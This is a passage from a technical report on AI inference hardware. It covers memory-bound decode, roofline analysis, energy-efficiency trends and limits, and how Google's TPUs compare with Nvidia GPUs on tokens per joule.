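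The roofline also leaves out some of the energy a chip uses. A GPU multiplies matrices in blocks of fixed size, so with a small batch it pads the blocks with zeros and may perform up to 64 times as many operations as necessary. This takes no extra time because the chip is waiting for memory anyway. But in tests with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the padding accounted for up to 20.5% of the energy the chip used beyond its idle draw. Karfakis and colleagues also found A100 runs that took nearly the same time but differed in energy use by up to a factor of 6.6. A buyer who cares about tokens per joule therefore cannot rely on a speed calculation.

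Their model was off by 3.0% to 6.8% on average, depending on the type of run, without being adjusted to fit measurements of language models. They checked its energy estimates only on A100s, so the accuracy of those estimates on newer chips is unknown.

### Ma and Patterson's diagnosis

Ma and Patterson argue that today's accelerators, with their large dies full of arithmetic units, are poorly suited to decode. They see memory and the delay on links between chips as the main problems, and advise researchers to work on these instead of on more arithmetic.

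Their case for memory rests partly on long-run trends. The 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep growing. DRAM density is also increasing more slowly than before. Quadrupling it used to take three to six years, but quadrupling it from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 will take more than ten.

Almost every recent change in models has increased the demand for memory. Mixture-of-experts models have more weights to store. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate text before they answer, and this text fills the cache, as do long prompts and retrieved documents. Of the trends Ma and Patterson list, only diffusion mainly needs more arithmetic. A diffusion model produces all its output at once and then refines it.

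Inference once ran on a single chip, so network delay hardly mattered, but a large model now occupies many chips, so the links between them matter. Larger memories would help indirectly, because a model that fits on fewer chips needs fewer exchanges. Ma and Patterson base their proposed remedies, such as stacking flash like HBM or placing processors next to the memory, on this diagnosis.

Their position paper has no measurements from a running service. The 80-fold figure is for the 64-bit arithmetic of scientific computing, while language models use 16 bits or fewer. Makers of general-purpose accelerators are also working on the memory problem, which weakens the case for a separate inference chip. Vera Rubin, for example, has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of Blackwell Ultra.

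Comparing the H200 with the H100 is close to an experiment on whether memory limits the work. The two chips have the same Hopper design and power rating, but the H200 has 1.4 times the memory bandwidth and nearly twice the capacity. In NVIDIA's own preliminary tests, the H200 ran Llama 2 70B up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100 and GPT-3, on eight GPUs, 1.6 times as fast. These gains exceed the increase in bandwidth because the extra capacity allowed larger batches. In the Llama test, the H100 served eight requests at once and the H200 served 32.

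### How fast decode could become

The roofline treats a system as one chip with one memory, whereas *LIMINAL* also includes the delay between chips. For each layer of a model, it counts the operations and the bytes to be read, converts each count to a time, and adds the longer of the two to the time that chips spend waiting for one another's results. Its predictions had a mean error of 7.6% when compared with models running on real hardware, and the paper then applies the method to systems that nobody has built.

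Sankaralingam, one of its designers, gave updated results in a talk. *Serving Intelligence* lists the highest speed that a single user could receive from well-tuned chips with HBM3, the generation of memory in the H100:

| Model | 8 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 80 tokens/s | 780 tokens/s |
| Llama 3 70B | 381 tokens/s | 2,100 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek V3 | 522 tokens/s | 2,400 tokens/s |
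| GPT-OSS-120B | 3,200 tokens/s | 5,000 tokens/s |

Using sixteen times as many chips provides sixteen times the bandwidth, but the speedup is smaller than that for every model. At 780 tokens a second, Llama 3 405B takes 1.28 milliseconds per token. Reading the weights takes about 0.8 milliseconds of that, at the 4 terabytes a second per chip that *LIMINAL* assumes for HBM3. The chips spend most of the remaining time waiting for one another, because they have to combine their results in every layer before starting the next.

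The same effect limits what faster memory can do. In *LIMINAL*'s calculations, two to four times the bandwidth of HBM3 greatly increases speed per user, but further increases help less and less. With DRAM stacked on the processor (8 times the bandwidth) or weights held entirely in SRAM (30 times), the delay between chips largely determines the speed, so cutting that delay below 2.5 microseconds helps substantially. Such systems could sustain 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second with contexts of 128,000 tokens. Davies and colleagues think large gains beyond 10,000 tokens a second will need new algorithms as well as new hardware.

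Arithmetic rarely limits the work in these results. With small batches, the modelled chips use at most 1% of their matrix capacity. However, all three DRAM-based designs become compute-bound when running DeepSeek V3 with large batches and short contexts.

*LIMINAL* also shows that an operator can gain a lot without new hardware. For Llama 3 70B with contexts of about 4,000 tokens, reducing each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second allows a larger batch and raises output per watt nearly 30-fold. No memory technology in the study produces a gain nearly as large. An operator should compare a specialised chip with a GPU that already runs at a sensible batch size, because otherwise the chip's measured advantage will include gains that batching alone would have brought.

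### Ways to do more with each byte

Model designers and programmers can also raise arithmetic intensity without changing the chip, and if they raise it far enough, special memory is no longer justified.

Speculative decoding directly increases the arithmetic done for each reading of memory. The main model checks several guessed tokens in one pass, much as it would process a short prompt. If it checks four positions at once, each reading of the weights and the user's KV cache supports four times as much arithmetic. Ordinary batching cannot achieve this for the KV cache.

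In the earlier example of 105 conversations on an H200, checking four positions raises the arithmetic time from 8 to 32 milliseconds per step. Reading still takes 29.3 milliseconds, so the work becomes compute-bound and faster memory would not speed it up. If each guess has a 70% chance of being right, and a wrong guess invalidates those after it, a step yields about 2.5 tokens on average. Output rises about 2.3-fold, not counting the time spent guessing.

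Wrong guesses waste arithmetic, so speculative decoding raises output only when the chip has arithmetic capacity to spare. On a chip that was already compute-bound, the same four-position check would quadruple the arithmetic for 2.5 times the tokens, so output per second would fall by more than a third. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for serving models, tested speculative decoding on AMD GPUs and found that its effect on output depended on the guessing method, the number of tokens guessed, the model and the task.

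Moving both weights and arithmetic from 16 bits to 8 halves the time needed to read the weights and doubles the H200's arithmetic speed, so the model runs twice as fast but the balance stays at about 206 users. Storing the weights at 4 bits while calculating at 8 lowers the balance to about 103 users, if the cache is ignored. The H200 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so this is the only way for it to benefit from 4-bit weights.

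DeepSeek's models use compressed attention, which keeps one compact vector per token in each layer instead of separate keys and values. All 128 attention heads use that vector, so each byte of cache supports 512 operations. This is above the H200's corner at 412, so attention becomes compute-bound. Patel and Singh's claim that attention during decode stays memory-bound at any batch size is true of Llama 3 but not of this design.

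By Sankaralingam's figures, extending the contexts of 32 users from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens also takes much less space with DeepSeek V3, which needs another 133 GB compared with 976 GB for Llama 3 405B. The longer contexts raise DeepSeek V3's overall intensity with 32 users from about 8 operations per byte to 90. An H200 would still be memory-bound at that intensity, but a larger batch would bring arithmetic and memory traffic closer to balance.

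Karfakis and colleagues tested which hardware improvement would save the most energy when running DeepSeek V3. They simulated 144 A100s handling contexts of 16,000 tokens and giving each user at least 15 tokens a second, then doubled one property of the chips at a time. No upgrade saved more than 6% if nothing else changed. When they also chose the best new batch size and way of dividing the model, doubling the bandwidth saved 26% of the energy per token and doubling the arithmetic speed saved 31%. Faster arithmetic let the system serve more users at once while still meeting the speed target.

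This is the strongest evidence here that decode is limited by more than memory. The difference between the two upgrades is about as large as the simulation's average error, so it is uncertain which helps more, but both clearly matter. The result also depends on a slow speed target and a language model with compressed attention. In another simulation, of a smaller DeepSeek model on eight GPUs, Karfakis and colleagues stacked DRAM on the processor and left the arithmetic units unchanged. Decode ran up to 1.85 times as fast as on ordinary A100s, while training sped up by only 17%.

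A third simulation compared types of memory with equal bandwidth, for a model with 235 billion weights. Above 20 tokens a second per user, HBM gave 12% to 15% more tokens per joule than GDDR7, the memory in graphics cards, because it used less energy per bit. At slower speeds, GDDR7 gave up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule as HBM, because it had 128 GB per GPU against HBM's 40 GB and could hold larger batches. Below 6 tokens a second, an even larger memory gave the most tokens per joule, although it used more energy per bit. An operator whose users accept slower output may therefore do better with more memory than with faster memory.

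### When the chip does not reach its bandwidth

The calculations so far assume that a memory-bound chip reads at its full rated speed. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured whether GPUs do so when serving one user at a time, as in a robot or a car, where memory reads can't be shared across a batch.

Chen ran three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia GPUs, with four context lengths from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. All used 16-bit weights. Four of the 48 combinations ran out of memory, which left 44. For each, Chen timed 30 decode steps after five warm-up steps and compared the median with the memory floor, the time needed to read the weights and cache at the chip's rated bandwidth. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B with the shortest context:

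| GPU | Rated bandwidth | Memory floor | Measured step | Floor as share of measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 GB/s | 51.2 ms | 63.2 ms | 81% |
| L40S | 864 GB/s | 17.8 ms | 24.6 ms | 72% |
| A100 | 2,039 GB/s | 7.5 ms | 24.2 ms | 31% |
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 4.6 ms | 17.0 ms | 27% |

The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth of the L4 but was only 3.7 times as fast. Chen suspected that the time needed to start each operation was limiting its speed. A GPU runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels, nearly 300 per token for Qwen, and by default the server's CPU launches them one by one. A slow GPU takes long enough to run each kernel that the CPU can launch the next one in the meantime, but on a fast GPU the launches take up a large part of the time per token.

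To test the explanation, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the whole series once and replays it with a single command. In ten fresh sessions on the H100, the average step fell from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, a speed-up of 1.26 times. On the L4 the speed-up was only 1.03 times. Chen had decided in advance that a speed-up below about 1.15 times on the H100, or above that on the L4, would count against the explanation.

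The experiment shows that launch overhead is real and matters more on fast chips. Chen also calls it the binding constraint on the H100, but the measurements do not fully support that. The replay removed 3 of the roughly 10 milliseconds by which the step exceeded its floor. The floor was still only about 39% of the step, so something else must account for the remaining 7 milliseconds or so.

The study also used small models, standard PyTorch software and rented GPUs. Commercial serving software already uses CUDA Graphs, and batching spreads the overhead over more tokens. With four users instead of one, the H100 produced 3.2 times as many tokens. Dividing a large model among many chips increases the overhead's share of the time, because each chip reads less per kernel while the number of kernels stays about the same.

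Compression can similarly save less time than expected. On the L4, 4-bit weights should have cut the step from 62 to about 13 milliseconds. One software library cut it only to 59, a second to 45, and a third, whose kernels suited that GPU, to 17. The first library converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying them, which uses up most of the time saved.

Larger systems have the same problem. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) describes running the model MiniMax M3 on four AMD MI355X GPUs. With 32 simultaneous requests, better software alone raised output from 109 to 342 tokens a second per GPU. Quadrupling the number of requests then raised output only 1.8 times, to 624, so each request was served more slowly. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers raised it to 717, only 15% more. If reading the weights had been the main limit, that switch would have nearly doubled output. The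 best result with speculative decoding on the same layout was 682, 9% above the 8-bit figure.

### When faster memory would help

An operator can combine these methods by calculating the reading time and the arithmetic time for the real model, batch size and context length, then measuring how long a decode step takes.

If the measured time is close to the reading time and well above the arithmetic time, speed will rise almost in proportion to memory bandwidth. This is usual for services that promise each user high speed and therefore keep batches small, and for long contexts with Llama-style attention. With 105 conversations of 4,096 tokens on an H200, bandwidth could rise 3.7-fold before arithmetic became the limit. With three contexts of 131,072 tokens, it could rise 38-fold. In both cases, a single chip with twice the bandwidth would be about twice as fast.

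If arithmetic takes longer than memory access, faster memory will not speed up the work. This is the case for prefill, large batches of short requests, and many services that combine speculative decoding or compressed attention with a full batch. Operators who have not adopted these techniques should try them before buying a specialised chip, because the techniques can remove the memory bottleneck that the chip is meant to fix.

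If the measured time is far above both the memory time and the arithmetic time, the cause is probably software or delays between chips. For Qwen on the H100 with CUDA Graphs, doubling the bandwidth would save 2.3 of 11.8 milliseconds if nothing else changed, making it only 1.24 times as fast. A chip with much faster memory therefore also needs to start each operation more quickly and, for large models, needs faster links between chips. These improvements matter most for designs that keep the weights in SRAM, because they read the weights so quickly that small fixed delays make up much of each step.

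## Projecting how fast general-purpose chips will improve

A company that starts designing an inference chip today will sell it in two or three years, and buyers will compare it with the GPUs on sale by then. In September 2022, Nvidia released the H100, which reads memory at 3.35 terabytes a second. A team that set out that month to double this speed, and took three years, would have launched a chip reading at 6.7 terabytes a second against Blackwell Ultra, which reads at 8. The designer therefore has to forecast the competing GPU, as does a buyer deciding whether to wait for the new chip.

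### Published growth rates

Operations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and every 2.7 years after that, as Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) note in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. Estimates of how fast the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves range from 26% to 40% a year.

The lowest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covers chips that researchers commonly used in notable machine-learning experiments between 2010 and 2023. For 43 of these chips, Epoch AI divided peak 32-bit arithmetic speed by thermal design power. This ratio doubled every 3.0 years, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 3.3. It leaves out matrix units and shorter number formats, which account for much of the progress in AI chips.

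Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) tracks only the leading GPUs and TPUs, whose efficiency doubled every two years. The two most efficient chips for 16-bit matrix arithmetic in October 2024 were Meta's custom MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion operations per second per watt, and the H100, at up to 1.4 trillion.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measured the energy efficiency of whole installations by dividing peak 16-bit arithmetic performance by the power the site needed, including networking and cooling. Across 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they first ran, between 2019 and early 2025, efficiency rose 34% a year, with a 90% interval of 25% to 43%. It jumped whenever a new chip arrived, while cooling and power conversion improved by less than 5% a year.

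| Estimate | Growth per year | Over three years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common AI chips, 32-bit arithmetic | 26% | 2.0× | 3.2× |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 16-bit arithmetic | 34% | 2.4× | 4.3× |
| Leading GPUs and TPUs | 40% | 2.7× | 5.4× |

The rates differ because they cover different hardware and arithmetic, and because a chip's power rating leaves out some of the power a whole site uses. They are still compatible, since the interval for supercomputers includes the other two.

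Where owners had not published a site's power, Pilz and colleagues assumed that the chips used a fixed share of the computing equipment's power. That share may change as chips improve. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts GPUs at about 40% of the power in AI data centres. If a new GPU halved its energy per operation and everything else stayed the same, the site would use only 20% less power.

The same page still gave roughly 40% a year for AI hardware in late 2026. Epoch AI's newer estimate is for price. *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI calculates that it grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. A forecast for two or three years ahead therefore depends heavily on how many new chip generations arrive in that time.

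AMD aims to improve faster, making its racks 20 times as efficient by 2030 as in 2024, according to DataCenterNews. To meet that goal, efficiency would have to grow by 65% a year. This company target counts gains from memory, links and software as well as from the chips.

### Arithmetic and bandwidth per watt

The first three rates are for peak arithmetic speed, which often does not limit decode. In Epoch AI's 2023 study, 32-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth doubled only about every four years. For a memory-bound service, bandwidth per watt is a better guide to tokens per joule than peak arithmetic per watt.

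| GPU | Approximate power rating | 16-bit operations per second per watt | Bandwidth per watt | Operations per byte at the roofline's corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 300 W | 0.4 trillion | 3.0 GB/s | 133 |
| A100 (2020) | 400 W | 0.8 trillion | 5.1 GB/s | 152 |
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 trillion | 4.8 GB/s | 296 |
| H200 (2024) | 700 W | 1.4 trillion | 6.9 GB/s | 206 |
| GB300 (2025) | 1,400 W | 1.8 trillion | 5.7 GB/s | 313 |
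| Rubin (2026) | 1,800 to 2,300 W | – | 10 to 12 GB/s | – |

The arithmetic rates come from Epoch AI's list of accelerators and are for dense matrices, without skipped zeros. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the bandwidth of the H100, the H200 and the B200. GB300's GPUs have the same bandwidth as the B200. Rubin's bandwidth is calculated from the 2.8-fold gain over Blackwell Ultra that Ibarra and colleagues report. Rubin's power rating depends on how the operator sets up the chip and is the least certain number here. The last column is the arithmetic rate divided by the bandwidth, so the power ratings do not affect it.

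Between the A100 and GB300, arithmetic per watt rose 2.3-fold, but bandwidth per watt rose only 1.1-fold because total bandwidth nearly quadrupled while the power rating rose 3.5-fold. Nvidia gave each GPU much faster memory without greatly reducing the energy each memory read takes. Over the same period, the roofline's corner moved from 152 to 313 operations per byte, so a job now needs about twice the arithmetic intensity to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy.

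Rubin partly reverses this trend. Its HBM4 memory provides roughly twice the bandwidth per watt of GB300's. If arithmetic at every precision doubled, as it did at 8 and 4 bits, the roofline's corner would fall by 29%.

The effect on decode can be estimated with Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, serving conversations of 4,096 tokens. These figures assume that reading memory takes all the time and that each GPU draws its full rated power, so they somewhat overstate energy use:

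| GPU | Conversations | Data read per step | Time per step | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 105 | 140 GB | 29 ms | 0.20 J |
| GB300 | 105 | 140 GB | 18 ms | 0.23 J |
| GB300 | 325 | 288 GB | 36 ms | 0.16 J |
| Rubin | 325 | 288 GB | 13 ms | 0.07 to 0.09 J |

At the same batch size, GB300 is faster than the H200 but uses slightly more energy per token. It becomes more efficient only when the operator fills its larger memory with more conversations. Rubin has the same memory capacity as GB300, so its gain comes from bandwidth alone. That gain is close to the twofold gain per megawatt that benchmarks found at ordinary chat speeds.

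### Where the gains come from

Smaller transistors used to bring most of the improvement, but energy use now depends more on the wires between them. Charging a wire takes energy in proportion to its length and to the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues report that the industry's 2022 roadmap projects that the spacing between transistor gates will shrink from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, that voltage will fall from about 0.7 volts today to 0.6, and that the wires' capacitance per unit length will not improve. If wire length shrinks in step with gate spacing, these changes would make each operation about 1.7 times as efficient over about 15 years, or 4% a year. Manufacturers can repeat this kind of gain, but it is far too small to sustain growth of 26% to 40%.

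Shorter number formats have contributed much more. In Epoch AI's 2023 study, chips were on average 8 times as fast in 16-bit matrix arithmetic as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 13 times as fast at 8 bits and 18 times at 4 bits, though part of this gain came from the matrix units rather than the shorter formats. The B200 can do 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, about four times its 16-bit rate. Over the three years from the H100 to the GB300, 16-bit performance per watt rose only 1.3-fold, or about 8% a year, so most of the improvement in peak efficiency came from adding a 4-bit format.

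Designers cannot halve the number of bits many more times, because only 2 and 1 are left after 4, and models lose accuracy as the formats shrink. Rubin makes a smaller reduction, in the number of bits used to store weights. For each block of 512 weights, the chip keeps a table of eight values and stores each weight as a 3-bit number that picks one of them. This takes 3.125 bits per weight, including the table. The chip looks up each value inside its matrix units and multiplies at 8 bits, so the format reduces memory traffic but does not speed up the multiplication.

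The new format would reduce storage for Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights from about 1,490 GB in a common 4-bit format to 1,094 GB. Memory-bound decode with small batches would benefit directly, because the chip would read 26% fewer bytes of weights. Ibarra and colleagues caution that accuracy will depend on how well software chooses the eight values. Each new table has to suit 512 weights, while Nvidia's 4-bit format adjusts to groups of 16.

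Rubin can also discard half of the intermediate values in attention while a model runs, which doubles the speed of the matrix arithmetic that follows. Nvidia has published no accuracy data for this feature, and it offers little to a memory-bound service.

Circuit designers can still remove overhead from the arithmetic. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, whereas a simple 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. They assume that at least a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, which leaves roughly ten times as many transistors as the multiplier needs. Some of the extra transistors do necessary work, such as moving data and controlling the calculation. A chip that shares control logic among more arithmetic units can cut the overhead, but it will run fewer kinds of program well.

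Nvidia's move from servers of 8 linked GPUs to racks of 72 brought a separate gain, because operators could spread a model's experts over more chips and give each expert a larger batch. Vera Rubin keeps the 72-GPU rack, so the move from Blackwell to Rubin does not repeat this gain. Communication within the rack can still get faster. Ibarra and colleagues put the delay on Blackwell's links at several times that of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Rubin shortens this delay by having GPUs exchange fewer messages per transfer.

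*InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes software as adding continuous gains to the jump that new hardware brings each year. Software improvements probably explain most of the difference between Vera Rubin's tenfold lead over GB200 in 2025 and its much smaller lead over GB300 in July 2026, since the two Blackwell systems have similar hardware.

Engineers can make these gains again on each new design, but only until a program comes close to the limits of the hardware. How soon that happens depends on how much old code they can reuse. Hopper's low-level programs do not run on Blackwell, so engineers had to rewrite them. Blackwell's programs run on Rubin, which gives Rubin a quicker start, although engineers still have to tune them for full speed. Feynman, the generation after Rubin, has a new architecture, so engineers will have to rewrite much more code, and its first benchmark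 results may understate what it will eventually achieve.

### How far conventional chips can go

Ho and colleagues estimate how efficient arithmetic could become on CMOS chips, the ordinary silicon chips that nearly all computers use. They add the energy lost in switching transistors to the energy lost in charging wires:

$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L\, L\, N\, V^2$$

Here *Q* is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and *N*ₜ is the number of switches per operation. In the second term, *C* is the capacitance of a metre of wire, *L* the average length of a wire, *N* the number of wires charged per operation and *V* the voltage. The formula leaves out leakage, the current that flows even when transistors are not switching, because it is small in modern designs.

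They gave each quantity a range and drew many random combinations. Some of the ranges are very wide:

| Quantity | Today | Range for a fully optimised chip |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance of wire | 200 pF per metre | 20 to 200 pF per metre |
| Average wire length | about 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Voltage | about 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

For the same number of wires, the values in the table would make wires from 1.7 times (the worst values) to more than 9,000 times (the best) as efficient as they are now. The central estimate for the whole chip is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues divide this by 16 to convert it to 16-bit operations, since the size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. The result is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, with a range of about 40 to 1,000 times within one standard deviation.

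Hardware that improves by 40% a year would take about 16 years from the H100 to reach the central estimate, or about 23 years at 26% a year. The limit is therefore too distant to affect the choice of a chip that will ship within three years. The estimate assumes digital chips that separate memory from logic and lose nearly all the energy of each switch as heat. It does not apply to analogue chips, to chips that compute inside the memory, or to reversible circuits, which would recover some of that energy.

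The estimate has a larger gap for decode. Ho and colleagues wanted an upper bound, so they considered mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic units and left out the long ones to memory. By their figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules and reading one bit from DRAM takes about 5. A chip serving a single user with 16-bit weights performs two operations per weight, so it uses 0.3 picojoules on arithmetic and 80 picojoules on fetching the weight. Making the arithmetic 200 times as efficient would save less than 1% of this energy.

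Ma and Patterson's figures for an HBM4 stack work out to 41 GB a second per watt, which gives a rough ceiling for HBM. A GPU that used all its power for such stacks, with none left for arithmetic or moving data across the chip, would have three to four times Rubin's bandwidth per watt. Any larger improvement would need memory that uses less energy per bit. Memory-bound decode on ordinary GPUs thus has far less room to improve than arithmetic, unless models and software reduce the bytes read per token.

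### What to assume for the next few years

A single growth rate gives a poor forecast for decode. Bandwidth per watt rose about 2% a year between the A100 and GB300, then roughly doubled in one generation with Rubin. Extrapolating from the first five years would have missed that jump, and treating the jump as typical would mean assuming a new kind of memory every year.

For memory-bound decode in 2029, it is reasonable to plan for GPUs that generate two to four times as many tokens per joule as GB300 at the same number format. The lower figure assumes that GPUs improve no further than Rubin's bandwidth, and the upper one assumes improvement of 40% a year for four years. AMD's target pace would give more than seven times GB300's tokens per joule. A designer whose chip would only match Rubin has little reason to build it for efficiency alone, since Nvidia's next generation could be on sale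 before the chip ships.

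## Comparing GPUs and TPUs with custom inference chips

A designer who wants to beat the next GPU on tokens per joule can keep HBM and change what surrounds it. Such a chip leaves out features that only graphics, scientific computing or training would need, and uses the area and power for matrix units, paths to memory and links between chips. Google's recent TPUs and OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, follow this approach. Google's original TPU had 14 to 29 times the performance per watt of a GPU of its time, while OpenAI's best result at full throughput is 1.9 times that of a current GPU.

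### The first TPU

In 2013 Google calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, recognising their speech with neural networks would take twice the data-centre capacity the company had. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the inference chip Google designed in response.

The chip had a systolic array of 65,536 units that multiplied 8-bit numbers, and 28 MB of SRAM. Control logic took up only 2% of the die, because the designers left out caches, branch prediction and other features that raise a processor's average speed but make single response times less predictable. The chip could perform 92 trillion operations a second. It was rated at 75 watts and drew about 40 in use. It read its weights from ordinary DRAM at 34 GB a second.

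Google compared its TPU with two chips used in the same data centres in 2015: Intel's Haswell server CPU and Nvidia's K80, a card with two GPU dies. The tests used six neural networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work. For one network, 99% of answers had to arrive within 7 milliseconds. The K80 met that limit only with batches of 16, which held it to 37% of its maximum throughput. The TPU met it with batches of 200 and reached 80% of its own maximum.

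On average, one TPU was 13 to 15 times as fast as one K80 die. A TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a K80 server, or 25 to 29 times as much excluding the host CPUs' power. The abstract's better-known "30X - 80X" is a rounded range that also excludes the host CPUs' power, and its upper end compares the TPU with the CPU.

Much of the TPU's lead came from the number format, since the K80 did its arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that running every network at 8 bits on the CPU would have cut the TPU's lead over the CPU from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. The lead also depended on keeping the TPU busy. At 10% load, it still drew 88% of its full-load power, compared with 66% for the K80.

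Memory bandwidth limited even this chip. The array needed about 2,700 operations per byte of weights to reach its peak performance, and four of the six networks fell far short of this, so memory bandwidth limited their speed. In simulations, quadrupling the bandwidth tripled average performance, while a faster clock barely helped. With the K80's graphics memory, the TPU would have had 42 to 68 times the K80's performance per watt instead of 25 to 29 times. Google's next TPU used high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

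### Why the lead shrank

The first TPU gained most from low-precision numbers and a dense grid of multipliers, and Nvidia soon offered both. The TPU's theoretical peak arithmetic per watt was 66 times that of a K80 die, but about 6.5 times that of the P40, a newer GPU with 8-bit arithmetic. In 2017 Nvidia added matrix units in the V100, which could do 0.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, a third of the TPU's rate for 8-bit operations.

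The T4, a small inference GPU released in 2018, extended the matrix units to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, as Peake notes. *Dissecting the NVidia Turing T4 GPU via Microbenchmarking* (2019) measured much higher throughput on low-precision numbers for the T4 than for its predecessor, the P4.

Nvidia's progress came partly from better manufacturing. The K80, like the first TPU, used a 28-nanometre process, while the P40 used a 16-nanometre one. TPUs also benefited from this. *TPU v4* (2023) reports that the chip delivers 2.7 times the performance per watt of TPU v3, with about 40% of the improvement coming from manufacturing and the rest from design.

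TPUs and GPUs now share most of their main features. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026) lists systolic arrays, short number formats, HBM and custom high-speed links among the early TPU choices that other training accelerators later adopted. TPUs still have fewer, larger cores and simpler control. But a specialised design has far less overhead to remove when the chip it competes with already has matrix units and short number formats.

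### Ironwood against Blackwell

Ironwood, Google's TPU of 2025, has 192 GB of HBM and reads it at 7.3 terabytes a second, slightly slower than Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. By Google's figures, its peak performance per rated watt is nearly six times that of TPU v5p, from 2023, but a factor of two comes from 8-bit arithmetic, which v5p ran no faster than 16-bit arithmetic. The gain for decode is smaller than the peak figure implies, because bandwidth per watt rose only about 1.5-fold. In use, electricity emissions per operation fell by a factor of about 3.7, which suggests that real performance per watt rose by about as much.

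*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), published in September, reports the first outside inference test of Ironwood. It compares Ironwood with the B200 and the B300, the versions of Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra that Nvidia sells in eight-GPU servers. All three chips ran Qwen3.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion weights, using 8-bit numbers, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The tests didn't use speculative decoding or disaggregated serving. The throughput and cost figures count input and output tokens together.

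| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens per second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token at that point | 5.4 s | 3.8 s | 2.4 s |
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Implied tokens per second per chip, at 100 tokens per second per user | about 1,860 | about 2,170 | about 2,280 |

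The last row gives throughput, calculated by dividing each chip's hourly cost by its cost per token. The article's cost comparisons imply that owning and running an Ironwood chip costs about $1.21 an hour, a B200 $1.73 and a B300 $2.26. At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood's throughput was 5% higher than either GPU's, although its users waited longer for an answer to begin. At 100 tokens per second per user, its throughput was probably about 14% lower than the B200's, and its tokens were cheaper only because the chip cost less to own and run.

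None of these results is per watt. Ironwood would be more efficient than a B200 if it drew less than 1.05 times the B200's power at the slower speed, or less than 0.86 times at the faster one. Patel and Singh put Ironwood at roughly 600 watts, and OpenAI uses a rating of 1,200 watts for the Blackwell GPU in a GB200 rack. On those figures, Ironwood would produce 2.1 times as many tokens per joule at the slower speed and 1.7 times as many at the faster one. But the 600 watts is not a measurement. If Ironwood drew 1,000 watts, its lead would be only 26% at the slower speed and 3% at the faster one. A buyer who is short of power would therefore have to measure how much Ironwood draws.

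The test conditions also suited Ironwood. Ironwood has no 4-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia's chips are ahead when they run at 4 bits. With disaggregated serving, which Google has not yet fully optimised for outside customers, a GB300 rack led by about 30% per dollar at medium response times. Some of Qwen3.5's layers keep a fixed-size record instead of a growing KV cache, so the model puts less load on memory than Llama 3 in long conversations.

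Google's engineers had also spent hundreds of hours tuning this one model. One change to how the software allocated memory freed about 76 GB on the test system and raised output by 18% in a test with long answers. Other models will need similar work, especially those whose matrices do not fit the TPU's large arrays.

### TPU 8t and TPU 8i

Google's eighth-generation training chip, TPU 8t, uses the same three-dimensional torus network as earlier TPUs. Each chip links to six neighbours, and the two ends of every row are joined. The inference chip, TPU 8i, has a new network and 384 MB of SRAM, three times as much as Ironwood.

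In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message between the two most distant chips makes 16 hops. TPU 8i's Boardfly network connects a similar number of chips in a flatter hierarchy and needs only about seven hops, according to Ibarra and colleagues. Each TPU 8i chip also has twice Ironwood's link bandwidth. Shorter routes help decode because, as *LIMINAL* found, the delay between chips largely determines speed once memory is fast enough.

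The larger SRAM is meant to hold the KV cache of reasoning models and agents, so that the chip reads less from HBM. With Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, 384 MB holds the cache for about 2,300 tokens. A system of 1,152 chips could hold the cache for 2.7 million tokens, or about 20 contexts of 131,072 tokens each, if it used the SRAM for nothing else. A busy service would still keep most of its cache in HBM.

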